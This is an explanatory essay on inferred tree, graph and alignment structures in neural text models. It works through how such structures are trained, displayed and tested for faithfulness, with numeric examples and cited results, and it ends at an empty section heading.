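# Inferred Structures in Neural Text Models: When Inspecting Them Explains a Prediction

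## What an inferred structure is and when it counts as an explanation

Neural networks that process text usually turn each word into a list of numbers and combine those lists over many steps to produce an output, such as a label or a translation. Some of these models also work out a tree, a graph or an alignment for each input, without labelled examples of such structures, and use it to produce the output. This is called an inferred structure, or sometimes a "latent" or "induced" structure. Researchers often publish drawings of these structures to explain what the model did. The structures sometimes do explain it, but the drawing alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

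Take an invented film review: "The film is not funny or clever. The actors try hard. I left early." A classifier labels it negative. One thing its makers might display is a tree over the words of the opening sentence:

((The film) (is (not (funny (or clever)))))

The innermost brackets mark the words that combine first, so "not" applies here to "funny or clever" as a whole. This is a constituency tree, which groups neighbouring words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, show why the grouping matters with the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope". The man has the telescope if "with the telescope" groups with "man", and the speaker looked through it if the phrase groups with "saw the man". In a dependency tree, every word except a single root attaches to exactly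 one other word, called its head, and there are no phrases.

The makers might instead show a document graph whose nodes are the three sentences. A heavy line connects the verdict on the film to "I left early", and a faint one connects the verdict to the sentence about the actors. In *Rethinking Graph-Based Document Classification*, Bugueño and de Melo (2025) build such graphs for news articles and scientific papers. They train an attention model to classify the documents, keep the strongest links between sentences as edges, and then train a separate network on the resulting graphs.

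An alignment needs a second text. Suppose the model must decide whether the review implies the statement "The reviewer disliked the film". The display would be a grid of links between the two texts, with "disliked" tied to "not funny" and "film" to "film". In *SparseMAP*, Niculae, Martins and colleagues (2018) infer such links from only the correct label for each pair of sentences.

### Training a parser from labels alone

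Models that infer structure have two parts, a parser and a predictor. The parser scores possible structures and selects or averages them. The predictor uses the structure, and often the text, to produce the output. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys work that trains both parts together, with an error signal only from the final output.

It may seem odd that a label such as "negative" can teach anything about trees. The formula that Niculae, Martins and Cardie (2018), in *Towards Dynamic Computation Graphs via Sparse Latent Structure*, use for their sentiment classifier makes the mechanism visible:

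p(y | x) = Σ p(h | x) · p(y | h, x)

In this formula, x is the text, y is the label and h is a tree, and the sum runs over all possible trees. The parser supplies p(h | x), the weight of each tree. The predictor supplies p(y | h, x), the probability of the label given that tree and the text.

Suppose the parser considers only two trees for the review's opening sentence. The wide tree groups the words as not (funny or clever), and the narrow tree groups them as (not funny) or clever. The parser gives the wide tree a probability of 0.7 and the narrow tree 0.3. The predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 with the wide tree and 0.4 with the narrow one. The model's overall probability for "negative" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the parser gave the trees 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the overall probability would rise to 0.80. Since "negative" is the correct label, training pushes the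 parser towards the wide tree.

But suppose the predictor gives "negative" 0.9 along both trees. The output is then 0.9 however the parser divides its weight between them, so this example gives the parser no training signal. If most examples are like that, the tree the parser weights most heavily may mostly reflect its random initialization, even though it would look just as neat when printed.

Those random starting weights depend on the seed, a number that also fixes the order of the data in a training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed may produce models that label texts equally well but infer different trees.

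Some models use either a hard structure, which is one discrete tree, or a soft structure, which is a weighted average over many trees, instead of running the predictor once per tree. Hard structures are awkward to train because a small change in the scores usually leaves the highest-scoring tree the same, so the parser gets no error signal without some workaround. Soft structures are closely related to attention, the mechanism by which most current language models combine information. An attention weight measures how much one unit of text contributes to the updated representation of another, and the weights for each updated unit normally add up to one. Wu describes attention as a softened version of picking a single word. In *Learning Structured Text Representations*, Liu and Lapata (2017) constrain the weights so that each one equals an edge probability, the total probability of all trees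 that contain a given link.

Researchers had practical reasons for inferring structures. Earlier systems ran a separate parser, trained on sentences annotated by linguists, and passed its trees to the next component. According to Wu, the parser's mistakes carry over into later steps, annotation takes expertise and money, and the linguists' formalism may not suit the task. Liu and Lapata, who infer trees over words and over the sentences of a document, object that labelled data are "both difficult and highly expensive to produce".

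Some evidence suggests that models can learn structures suited to their task. *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures* (Choi, Yoo and Lee, 2017) describes a model that builds a tree by repeatedly merging two neighbouring words or phrases. It classified sentiment as positive or negative with 90.7 percent accuracy, against 88.0 percent for an earlier network that used conventional constituency trees. The paper also compares how a sentiment model and a natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, parsed the same sentence. The inference model grouped "i love this" first, while the sentiment model grouped "this very much" first. This may reflect the different tasks, but the paper shows only one model for each, so the difference could come from the random seed. The sentiment model's training data also included ready-made parse trees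 with a sentiment score for every phrase, not only whole-sentence labels.

In their conference tutorial *Latent Structure Models for Natural Language Processing*, Martins, Mihaylova and colleagues (2019) name interpretability as one of two main reasons for modelling structure, along with better generalization. They write that the learned structure offers "highly valuable insight into how the model organizes and composes information".

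According to *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026), explicit latent syntax ran into computational limits as language models grew, and mainstream models came to rely on attention alone. Researchers still study inferred graphs over sentences; *From Global to Local* (2026) is a recent example.

### Resemblance, good looks and use

Researchers who print an inferred tree may be claiming that it resembles what a linguist would draw, that it looks sensible to a reader, or that it shows what the model used. They often don't distinguish between these claims. Liu and Lapata, for example, call their structures "both interpretable and meaningful", which could cover all three.

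Resemblance is the easiest to measure, and most inferred trees score poorly on it. Wu concludes that trees learned from language-understanding tasks mostly fail to match linguists' formalisms and capture shallow units at best. The sentiment classifier of Niculae, Martins and Cardie assigned an average probability of 5.8 percent to the links drawn by CoreNLP, a conventional parser from Stanford, and an average of 28.9 percent to the flat tree, in which every word hangs directly from the root.

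A tree that no linguist would accept can still explain a prediction, because a model can still use it. Such trees may also make the model's predictions more accurate. On the same sentiment data, the predictor with inferred trees got 84.73 percent right, compared with 83.96 percent for one with flat trees and 83.25 percent for one that followed CoreNLP's trees.

A tree can also look sensible while breaking linguists' rules. For a phrase like "funny or clever", the Stanford convention makes the first word, "funny", the head. In two sentences that Niculae and colleagues display, their model favored a symmetric tree, with the conjunction above both of the words it joins. They find this order plausible, and arguably better suited to the way their predictor combines words. Choi and colleagues are also pleased that their models split a sentence at the word "which". They call the trees "visually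 plausible", and a reader can judge that much by looking.

It is much harder to see whether the model used the tree. The predictor of Niculae and colleagues does combine words along the trees, so the trees enter the computation. But another component first passes over the sentence in both directions and gives each word a representation that already reflects its neighbours. In the film review, "not" could have changed the representation of "funny" before the model applied any tree. This is a side route, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the inferred structure. A model with a side route can produce sensible trees even when its prediction depends very little on them.

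Good accuracy does not show that an inferred structure explains a prediction either. *From Global to Local* compares document graphs built with different methods of normalizing attention weights. Softmax, one of these methods, tends to produce a few heavily connected hub sentences. But classification results were largely comparable across the methods, so they do not justify treating the hubs as the reason for a label.

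### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this distinction come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

An explanation can easily be convincing without matching the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to justify each decision in text. This component learns what people find convincing, and nothing guarantees that its text matches the model's computation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to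 how the model decided.

They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or human-provided correct answers. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches a computation they do not understand. For inferred trees, this means that neither a reader's approval nor a good score against linguists' trees is evidence of faithfulness.

I think the best argument for inferred trees is that the tree is inside the model, unlike a justification added afterwards. But this argument is weaker than it seems.

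Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. One reason, given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is that a network's separate structure for computing contributions can still learn spurious correlations.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. By a strict standard, every method therefore fails. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, a tree might matter a great deal for reviews with negation but not at all for "Terrible film."

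Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree carries a risk, since almost any explanation is faithful to some degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts the graded view but requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. Some explanation methods give the same output even after the model's weights are randomized, so they explain nothing about the model.

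There is also no agreed scale for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg list is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful for inferred trees, because two copies of a model could reach the same labels through different trees, and each tree could be faithful to its own copy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to justify their choice of measure, partly by the form of the explanation and what it is supposed to explain.

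### More than a list of important words

A tree differs in form from a heat-map, which colours the words of a text by importance. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-maps go with the assumption that the parts of a text contribute to the prediction independently of each other. A tree is only worth drawing if the contribution of one part depends on others.

In the film review, a heat-map might colour "not", "funny" and "clever". It would look the same whether the model followed the wide tree or the narrow one, although "clever" is praise on the narrow tree. A faithful tree would show which one the model followed. In general, a structure has to show which units the model combined, in what order, or through which links. A document graph could show that "I left early" affected the label through the verdict on the film. An alignment could show that the model compared "disliked" with "not funny"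 rather than with "try hard". A flat tree shows no order of combination, so it adds nothing to the heat-map.

These are claims that can fail. If forcing the model onto the narrow tree leaves its output at 0.9, the wide tree was no part of the reason for the label, however sensible it looks. Anyone who wants to use an inferred structure as an explanation has several such checks to make:

- Find out how the display came from the parser's scores, since one drawn tree may stand in for an average over thousands.
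- Change or remove the structure and see whether the prediction changes with it.
- Retrain the model with other seeds and measure self-agreement, which is how similar the structures are that the separate copies assign to the same texts.
- Compare the structures with trivial ones, such as a chain, a balanced tree or a star, and in documents look for keywords that could explain the label without any tree.
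- Ask whether ordinary attention weights, whose own value as explanations is in dispute, would have given the reader the same information.
- For an alignment, test whether the linked words actually drive the model's comparison of the two texts.
- In a long text, check that the few links a person can take in are the ones that carry the decision.

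## From the model's scores to a tree one can look at

A parser scores every possible link between two words or two sentences, and a tree's score is usually the sum of its links' scores. One step converts these scores into the form the predictor uses. A second step, often run only after training, converts them into the tree shown in a paper. The two steps can produce different trees, depending mostly on how the model's designers got around an obstacle in training.

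### Why choosing the best tree stops the parser from learning

The simplest design would give the predictor only the highest-scoring tree. In the film review example, suppose the parser scores the wide tree, where "not" applies to "funny or clever", at 2.0, and the narrow tree, where "not" applies only to "funny", at 1.5. Training adjusts each number in the model according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that number rose slightly. If the narrow tree's score rises to 1.51, the predictor still gets the wide tree and the error stays the same, so the gradient is zero. It remains zero until the narrow tree's score reaches 2.0, where the choice switches from one tree to the other and the gradient is undefined.

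*Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (Mihaylova, Niculae and Martins, 2020) writes the parser's gradient as a product of three factors: how the parser's weights affect the scores, how the scores affect the chosen tree, and how the chosen tree affects the error. The second factor is zero, so the gradient is zero, and the parser keeps its random starting weights while the predictor trains normally.

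A model could avoid choosing a single tree by running the predictor on every tree and averaging the outputs, but a text of n units has n^(n−1) possible rooted trees. Three sentences have 9 trees, ten have a billion, and the words of a twenty-word sentence have about 5 × 10^24. Practical models therefore average with less computation, average over a short list of trees, or follow one tree and approximate the missing gradient.

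### Averaging over every tree

Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Attention Networks*, keep the weighted averaging of ordinary attention but take the weights from a distribution over whole trees. Each tree gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The weights are the resulting edge probabilities, so word j receives

c_j = Σ P(i is the parent of j) · x_i

where x_i is the vector of word i and the sum runs over all words. Kim and colleagues call this a soft parent. They compute the probabilities with the inside-outside algorithm, which reuses sums over shorter stretches of the sentence. The work grows with the cube of the sentence length, and every step is smooth, so the gradient reaches the parser.

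In this design, the predictor receives one blended vector per word rather than a tree. As Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, structured attention averages the trees first and then runs the predictor once. The earlier calculation of 0.75 for the film review instead ran the predictor on each tree and averaged the outputs. The two methods agree if the predictor is linear in the structure, but neural networks usually are not. A predictor that receives a 70-30 blend of the wide and narrow trees therefore need not output 0.75, and its output could even fall outside the range of its single-tree outputs, 0.4 to 0.9.

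Constraining attention to trees helps when the task calls for them. Kim and colleagues trained models to rewrite arithmetic formulas from operator-first notation into the usual notation, and measured how much of the output was correct before the first mistake. On formulas nested four deep, the deepest in training, structured attention scored 64.5 percent, simple attention 23.3 percent and a model without this attention layer 2.8 percent. At depth six, the scores were 18.2, 8.5 and 1.5 percent. The gain was much smaller on natural language inference, where structured attention reached 86.8 percent accuracy and simple attention 86.2 percent.

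To see what the inference model had learned, they searched for the highest-scoring tree for one example sentence. The tree, which they call "almost plausible", had the right main verb, "fighting", but did not attach "The" to "men". It summarizes the parser's scores, and the predictor never used it.

### The matrix-tree theorem on three sentences

The trees of Kim and colleagues cannot have crossing links. Links between the sentences of a document often cross, and the inside-outside algorithm is slow on long texts. Liu and Lapata therefore compute edge probabilities with Kirchhoff's 1847 matrix-tree theorem, which gives the total weight of all trees, including those with crossing links, without listing them individually. On their largest document dataset, one pass through the training set took 20 minutes, compared with about five hours for the inside-outside version.

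An invented document with three sentences, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. The parser's scores first go through the exponential function, so that adding the scores of links becomes multiplying their weights. Suppose the resulting weights are these:

| Parent | Child A | Child B | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sentence is the root) | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | – | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | – | 0.9 |
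| C | 1 | 0 | – |

An exponential is never exactly zero, so the zeros stand for negligible weights. Of the nine possible trees, five have a weight above zero:

| Tree | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A is the root, with B and C under it | 1.2 × 1 × 1 = 1.20 | 0.24 |
| A is the root, B is under A, C is under B | 1.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.08 | 0.21 |
| B is the root, A is under B, C is under A | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
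| B is the root, with A and C under it | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.18 |
| B is the root, C is under B, A is under C | 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.18 |

The weights of the trees rooted in A add up to 2.28 and those of the trees rooted in B to 2.80, for a total of 5.08. Dividing each tree's weight by 5.08 gives its probability.

The theorem reaches the same totals through a matrix called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the links from other sentences into that sentence. Every other entry is minus the weight of the link from the row's sentence to the column's sentence:

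| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1.9 |

The total for trees rooted in B is B's root weight times the determinant of the matrix that remains after deleting B's row and column. The determinant is 2 × 1.9 − (−1) × (−1) = 2.8, and B's root weight is 1, so the total is 2.80. For A, the determinant is 1 × 1.9 − (−0.9) × 0 = 1.9 and the root weight is 1.2, so the total is 2.28. For C, the determinant is 1 but the root weight is zero, so the total is zero.

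The calculation for B also shows why the theorem works. The product 2 × 1.9 = 3.8 is the total weight of all the ways to give A and C one parent each. In one of those ways, A and C are each other's parents, which forms a cycle rather than a tree. The determinant subtracts the weight of that cycle, 1 × 1 = 1.

For the edge probabilities, Liu and Lapata replace the first row of the Laplacian with the root weights and invert the matrix. Call the inverse M. The probability that sentence i is the root is its root weight times the entry of M in row i and column 1. The probability that i is the parent of j is

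P(i is the parent of j) = w_ij · M_jj − w_ij · M_ji

where w_ij is the weight of the link. The first term drops out when j is the first sentence, and the second drops out when i is. For the link from B to C, the two entries of M are 0.433 and −0.197, so the probability is 0.9 × (0.433 + 0.197) = 0.57. The list of trees confirms it. Three trees contain that link, and their weights of 1.08, 0.90 and 0.90 make up 57 percent of 5.08. The full set of edge probabilities is:

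| Parent | Child A | Child B | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sentence is the root) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| A | – | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.37 | – | 0.57 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 | – |

### The best tree and the edge probabilities

The best tree has A at the root with B and C under it. But B is more likely than A to be the root, with probability 0.55, and to be the parent of C, with probability 0.57. The trees rooted in B have more weight in total, but that weight is divided among three trees, so each has less than the best tree. The best tree's root and both of its links each have a probability below one half.

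The difference matters because the predictor uses the edge probabilities. In Liu and Lapata's model, each sentence's new vector combines its old vector, a blend of its possible parents and a blend of its possible children. For sentence C, the parent blend is 0.43 times the vector of A plus 0.57 times the vector of B. A reader who sees the best tree would conclude that C's context came from A, although B had the larger weight. The tree also puts B under A, although more than half of B's parent blend is a special vector for "no parent". These weights are what the predictor receives from the parser, but they do not measure influence on the label, which also depends on the vectors and on later layers.

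The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm is the usual way to extract the highest-scoring tree from the parser's scores. It picks the highest-scoring parent for each unit. If those picks form a cycle, it merges the cycle into a single unit, adjusts the scores of the links into it and repeats.

After training, Liu and Lapata ran it on what they call "attention scores", which are apparently the edge probabilities. This can give yet another tree. In the example, the one-root tree with the highest sum of edge probabilities has B at the root with A and C under it. Its sum is 0.55 + 0.37 + 0.57 = 1.49, against 1.33 for the best tree. The B-rooted tree is a reasonable summary because it shares the most links on average with a tree drawn at random from the parser's distribution. But its own probability is only 0.18, tied for the lowest of the five. Two researchers could therefore print trees with different roots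 from the same model and document without either making a calculation error.

Another shortcut is to draw each unit under its most likely parent. In the example, the most likely option for both A (0.45) and B (0.55) is to be the root, and the most likely parent of C is B. The result has two roots and leaves A unconnected, so it is not a tree. In other texts, the most likely parents can form a cycle.

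Real models can spread their probability much more thinly than in this example. Kim and colleagues also built a question-answering model that selects a sequence of supporting facts. In one example they show, with nine facts and three steps, the most likely sequence was the correct one, but it had only 5.6 percent of the probability, and the next two had 3.6 percent each. The correct sequence's share was about 40 times the 0.14 percent it would get from an even spread over all 729 sequences. Still, the other sequences together had more than 94 percent of the weight in the averaged vector.

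The best tree's share of the probability shows how much a picture of that tree leaves out, but this share can change without affecting a predictor that receives only edge probabilities. In the example, one pair of trees consists of the tree with B and C under A and the tree with A and C under B. Another pair consists of the chain from A to B to C and the chain from B to A to C. Both pairs contain the same roots and links in total, so moving equal amounts of probability from the two trees of one pair to the two trees of the other changes no edge probability. The best tree's share could be anything from 0.06 to 0.43, and the predictor would receive the same numbers.

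### Averaging over a short list of trees

Averages over all trees are also hard to inspect because every tree gets some weight, including absurd ones. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2018), in *Interpretable Structure Induction via Sparse Attention*, argue that such soft computation creates dense dependencies, which make it hard to disentangle the patterns behind a prediction. They propose sparse alternatives, which give most options a weight of exactly zero.

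For example, three separate options might score 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. Softmax, the usual normalization, gives them 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax, a sparse alternative, subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to one. Here it subtracts 0.3, which leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

SparseMAP extends this to trees and alignments. Niculae and colleagues define it as the set of edge probabilities u that maximizes

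Σ s_a · u_a − ½ Σ u_a²

where s_a is the score of link a and u_a is its probability. The maximization allows only values of u that some mixture of valid trees can produce. The first term favors the best tree, and without the second term the best tree would take everything. The second term penalizes certainty about individual links, which spreads the weight over a few trees when their scores are close. Small changes in the scores then shift those weights, so the parser gets a gradient.

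The algorithm starts the list with the best tree. It then lowers the scores of links that the current mixture already uses and looks for another high-scoring tree to add. After each addition, it recomputes the weights and drops any tree that no longer helps, continuing until no further tree improves the result. Because the algorithm needs only a method for finding the best structure, it can be used for one-to-one alignments between two texts, where the best alignment is easy to find but an exact average over all alignments is intractable.

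In structured attention, the predictor receives the averaged edge probabilities and runs once. In their sentiment classifier, Niculae and colleagues instead run the predictor separately along each tree on the list and average the outputs. I think this gives an inspector the clearest view of any of the averaging methods. Each tree has a weight and a prediction, and the output is exactly the sum of each tree's weight times its prediction. If the wide tree has a weight of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.9, and the narrow tree has a weight of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.4, they contribute 0.63 and 0.12 to an output of 0.75. A display could print each tree's weight and prediction beside it.

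The published lists show how much a single tree would hide. For the phrase "a vivid cinematic portrait", the classifier gave nonzero weight to sixteen trees. The flat tree came first with 28 percent, a tree that matched CoreNLP's output had 16 percent, and another tree shown beside them had 13 percent. For "lovely and poignant", the symmetric tree that Niculae and colleagues find plausible had 22.6 percent, only slightly more than the 21.4 percent for CoreNLP's tree.

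Running the predictor once per tree takes time. Training on the sentiment data was 4.7 times slower than with CoreNLP's trees and 6 times slower than with flat trees. The slowdown shrinks as the parser becomes more confident, and many unambiguous sentences end up with one tree.

The number of trees in such a list depends partly on a setting called the temperature. After training, Niculae and colleagues rescale the parser's scores by this factor, which they choose on validation data. The same trained parser could yield more or fewer trees at another temperature.

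Second, SparseMAP fixes the edge probabilities, but several lists may produce them, for the same reason that the best tree's share could vary in the three-sentence example. The search algorithm returns one of them. According to the 2023 monograph by Niculae and colleagues, starting the search from a random tree instead of the best one gives comparable performance. If the predictor uses only the edge probabilities, the choice of list doesn't affect the output. If it runs along each tree, the list to print is the one it used.

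### Following one tree with an approximate gradient

Other models do follow a single tree. For example, the model by Choi and colleagues repeatedly merges neighbouring words or phrases. Before each merge, it computes a vector for every pair it could merge and scores each candidate. It then merges one pair and leaves the rest unchanged.

During training, the model adds random noise to the scores and merges the pair with the highest result. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the highest noisy score is the same as drawing each candidate with its softmax probability. As *Unsupervised Learning of Explainable Parse Trees for Improved Generalisation* (2021) describes for the same kind of model, the forward pass, which computes the output, turns the result into a vector with 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. The gradient through this step would normally be zero, so the backward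 pass, which computes the gradient, uses the gradient of softmax instead, as if the model had blended all the candidates. This combination is called straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

For the words "not funny or clever", the first softmax might give "not funny" a probability of 0.3, "funny or" 0.1 and "or clever" 0.6. If the draw selects "or clever", the next step receives that merged phrase with nothing from the other two candidates mixed in. But training adjusts all three scores, so if "not funny" would have reduced the error, its score can rise even though the model did not choose it.

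The substitute gradient is strictly wrong, since it belongs to a computation the model did not perform. Mihaylova and colleagues offer an explanation of why such gradients can still work. The predictor's gradient at the chosen tree shows which links would have lowered the error if given more weight. One step in that direction gives a guess at what the tree should have been, and the parser can train on the guess as if it were a correct answer. They show that the basic straight-through method does this. SPIGOT, a related method, moves the guess to the nearest valid mixture of trees before the parser trains on it. Both methods need a predictor that can process mixtures, because otherwise there would be no gradient to start from.

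An inspector can read the tree that the predictor followed, so there is no gap like the one between edge probabilities and the best tree. But a single tree doesn't show how close the choice was, and choosing step by step can miss the most likely tree. Suppose the model merges "or clever" first with probability 0.6. It then either joins the result with "funny" (probability 0.55), which leads to the wide tree, or merges "not funny" (0.45), which leads to the narrow tree. Without noise, the model takes the top candidate at each step and builds the wide tree, whose probability is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. But the model can also reach the narrow tree by merging "not funny" first (0.3) and then "or clever" (0.8), so that tree's total probability is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.51. The predictor would then have trained mostly on the narrow tree but would follow the wide one once the noise is off.

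It is also unclear how well these methods find a structure that is really there. *Unsupervised Learning of Explainable Parse Trees for Improved Generalisation* notes that the Gumbel-softmax approximation makes it hard to recover even simple grammars. Mihaylova and colleagues compared substitute gradients with averaging on a task where they knew the intended structure. According to the monograph by Niculae and colleagues, both reached similar accuracy, but straight-through methods recovered the intended structure better, while averaging seemed to train faster and depend less on the starting weights. Similar accuracy therefore does not mean that the structures are equally worth inspecting.

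### Following one tree and learning from the result

REINFORCE, also called the score function estimator, comes from reinforcement learning and needs no gradient through the tree at all. The model draws a tree at random according to the parser's probabilities, runs the predictor on it and checks how good the output was. It then makes that tree more or less likely. The method rests on an identity:

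gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log p(h | x))

Here h is the sampled tree, and the reward could be the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label.

The two trees of the film review show why this method works and why it is noisy. The parser draws the wide tree with probability 0.7 and the narrow tree with probability 0.3, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.4. A small increase in the wide tree's score raises its own log-probability at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the narrow tree's at a rate of 0.7. Drawing the wide tree changes the wide tree's score by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and drawing the narrow tree changes it by 0.4 × (−0.7) = −0.28. The average is 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.105, which is the correct gradient, but 30% of the draws lower the wide tree's score even though that tree has the higher reward.

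The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as a running average of earlier rewards. With a baseline of 0.75, the wide tree yields an update of 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, and the narrow tree yields −0.35 × (−0.7) = 0.245. The average is still 0.105, but both draws now push towards the wide tree. The monograph recommends always using some such correction with this method.

Even with such corrections, sampling can perform much worse than an exact average. The monograph reports an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which one network picks one of 256 code words to indicate one of 16 images to a second network. The best sampling method, a form of REINFORCE, succeeded 55.4 percent of the time. Averaging over all code words succeeded 93.4 percent of the time but needed 256 runs of the receiving network per example. A sparse average did about as well with a mean of 3.1 runs.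 These numbers may not carry over directly to trees, since the network was choosing a single word.

Models trained with REINFORCE are not always less accurate, though. Niculae and colleagues compare their SparseMAP classifier with a latent-tree model that Yogatama and colleagues trained with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE model was more accurate on sentiment (86.5 percent against 84.7) and less accurate on natural language inference (80.5 percent against 81.9).

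The main advantage for inspection is that the predictor works only with complete, discrete structures, both in training and in use. The structure could even be a computer program that the predictor executes, because the predictor never has to run an average of two programs, which no compiler can do. An inspector can read the structure the model followed and the probability the parser gave it. If the model still samples when in use, the same text can get a different tree on the next run.

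### What to display

For a model that averages over all trees, the most accurate display is the edge probabilities themselves, as a table or as lines of varying thickness. This display gets crowded for long texts, so researchers often keep only edges above some threshold, which is another choice that can change what the display shows.

A single tree is easier to read and can be acceptable if it is properly labeled. The caption should show whether the tree comes from the parser's scores or from the edge probabilities. Each link should be labeled with its edge probability, and the whole tree with its share of the total. In the three-sentence example, the best tree would have 0.45 on its root, 0.45 and 0.43 on its links, and 0.24 for the whole tree. Readers would see from the 0.24 that they shouldn't rely on this tree, whereas a tree with a share of 0.95 would leave little out.

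For SparseMAP, the display can list the trees with their weights, along with the temperature. If there are too many trees to print, the display should also include the number left out and their combined weight.

For a model that follows one tree, the display should show the tree from the run that produced the prediction. It also helps to sample, say, a hundred more trees with the noise on and report how often each one appears. In the "not funny or clever" example, the narrow tree would appear about 51 times and the wide tree that the model followed about 33 times.

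## Testing whether the prediction depends on the structure

A drawing can match the parser's output exactly and still not explain the prediction, because the predictor may use information that bypasses the structure. Some of these bypasses are visible in a model's design. Tests can measure how much the prediction depends on the structure.

### Side routes to look for

The most common side route is an encoder that mixes the words before the tree is used, as in the film review. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained networks that combine words along five kinds of tree, once with plain word vectors and once with vectors from a network that had first read the sentence in both directions. With the extra network, the gap between the best and worst kinds of tree shrank on eight of their ten tasks. On natural language inference, it fell from 0.9 to 0.3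 percentage points.

Pooling also lets information bypass the root of the tree, because it combines the vectors of all the words and phrases into one, for example by averaging them. On the task of naming the relation between two marked nouns, four kinds of tree scored between 67.7 and 69.6 percent without pooling. With pooling by attention weights, they scored between 72.1 and 72.5 percent, and a network with no tree also reached 72.5 percent. The higher accuracy gives designers a reason to add pooling, but the choice of tree then hardly affected the score.

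Some predictors can also read the text directly. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studies a question-answering system that builds a small program for each question from modules such as "find" and "filter". One optional module skips these steps and predicts the answer directly from the passage. When training included no correct programs, adding this module raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs match human annotations less closely.

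### Retraining without the structure

The simplest test is to train the model again without the inferred structure and compare accuracy. Niculae and colleagues did this by fixing the tree in advance. Their inferred trees beat flat trees by a small margin on sentiment and by even less, 0.13 points, on natural language inference (81.87 against 81.74 percent). The inferred trees scored 92.25 percent at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, lower than flat trees (92.56) and plain left-to-right order (92.71). Differences this small could come from the random seed.

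Removing a tree can also change the number of parameters and the amount of computation. A fairer comparison keeps the tree-shaped network and gives it trees that anyone could draw without reading the text. Shi and colleagues used three such trees. A balanced tree repeatedly splits the words in half, a left-branching tree adds one word at a time from the left, and a right-branching tree does the same from the right. They compared these with constituency trees from a conventional parser and trees inferred by the method of Choi and colleagues.

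Five of the tasks classified single sentences, two concerned the relation between two sentences, and three had the network generate a sentence from the encoded one. The component that produced the output stayed the same throughout, and each score is an average of five runs. The table gives results on five tasks for networks with the extra reading step. The first three columns show accuracy in percent, and the last two BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text.

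| Tree | Noun relations | Inference | Missing conjunction | Translation | Reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 69.2 | 82.9 | 53.7 | 22.3 | 75.3 |
| Conventional parser | 68.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 80.4 |
| No tree | 67.4 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 21.3 | 67.0 |

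A trivial tree came first or tied for first on eight of the ten tasks. The inferred trees won the other two by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

Shi and colleagues looked for the reason in the shape of the trees. In a balanced tree, every word is only a few merges from the root, so less information gets lost. To test this, they generated random trees whose shape they varied gradually from left-branching to balanced. On the three tasks they tried, scores generally rose as the trees became shallower. Right-branching trees did best when the network generated text. They place the first words closest to the final vector, which matters because text is generated from left to right and an early mistake spoils what follows.

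A tree can therefore raise accuracy through its shape alone, without containing any information about the sentence. If a model with inferred trees beats a model with none, the particular links in those trees may not have contributed to the improvement.

The result does not hold for every task. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes language models that learn to produce sentences together with the brackets of their parse trees. Left-branching and right-branching brackets made these models worse at predicting text and much worse on tests of grammatical generalization. The experiment shows that real syntax can help, but it does not show that a model would infer syntax unaided, because the researchers supplied the trees.

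### A task that requires the right tree

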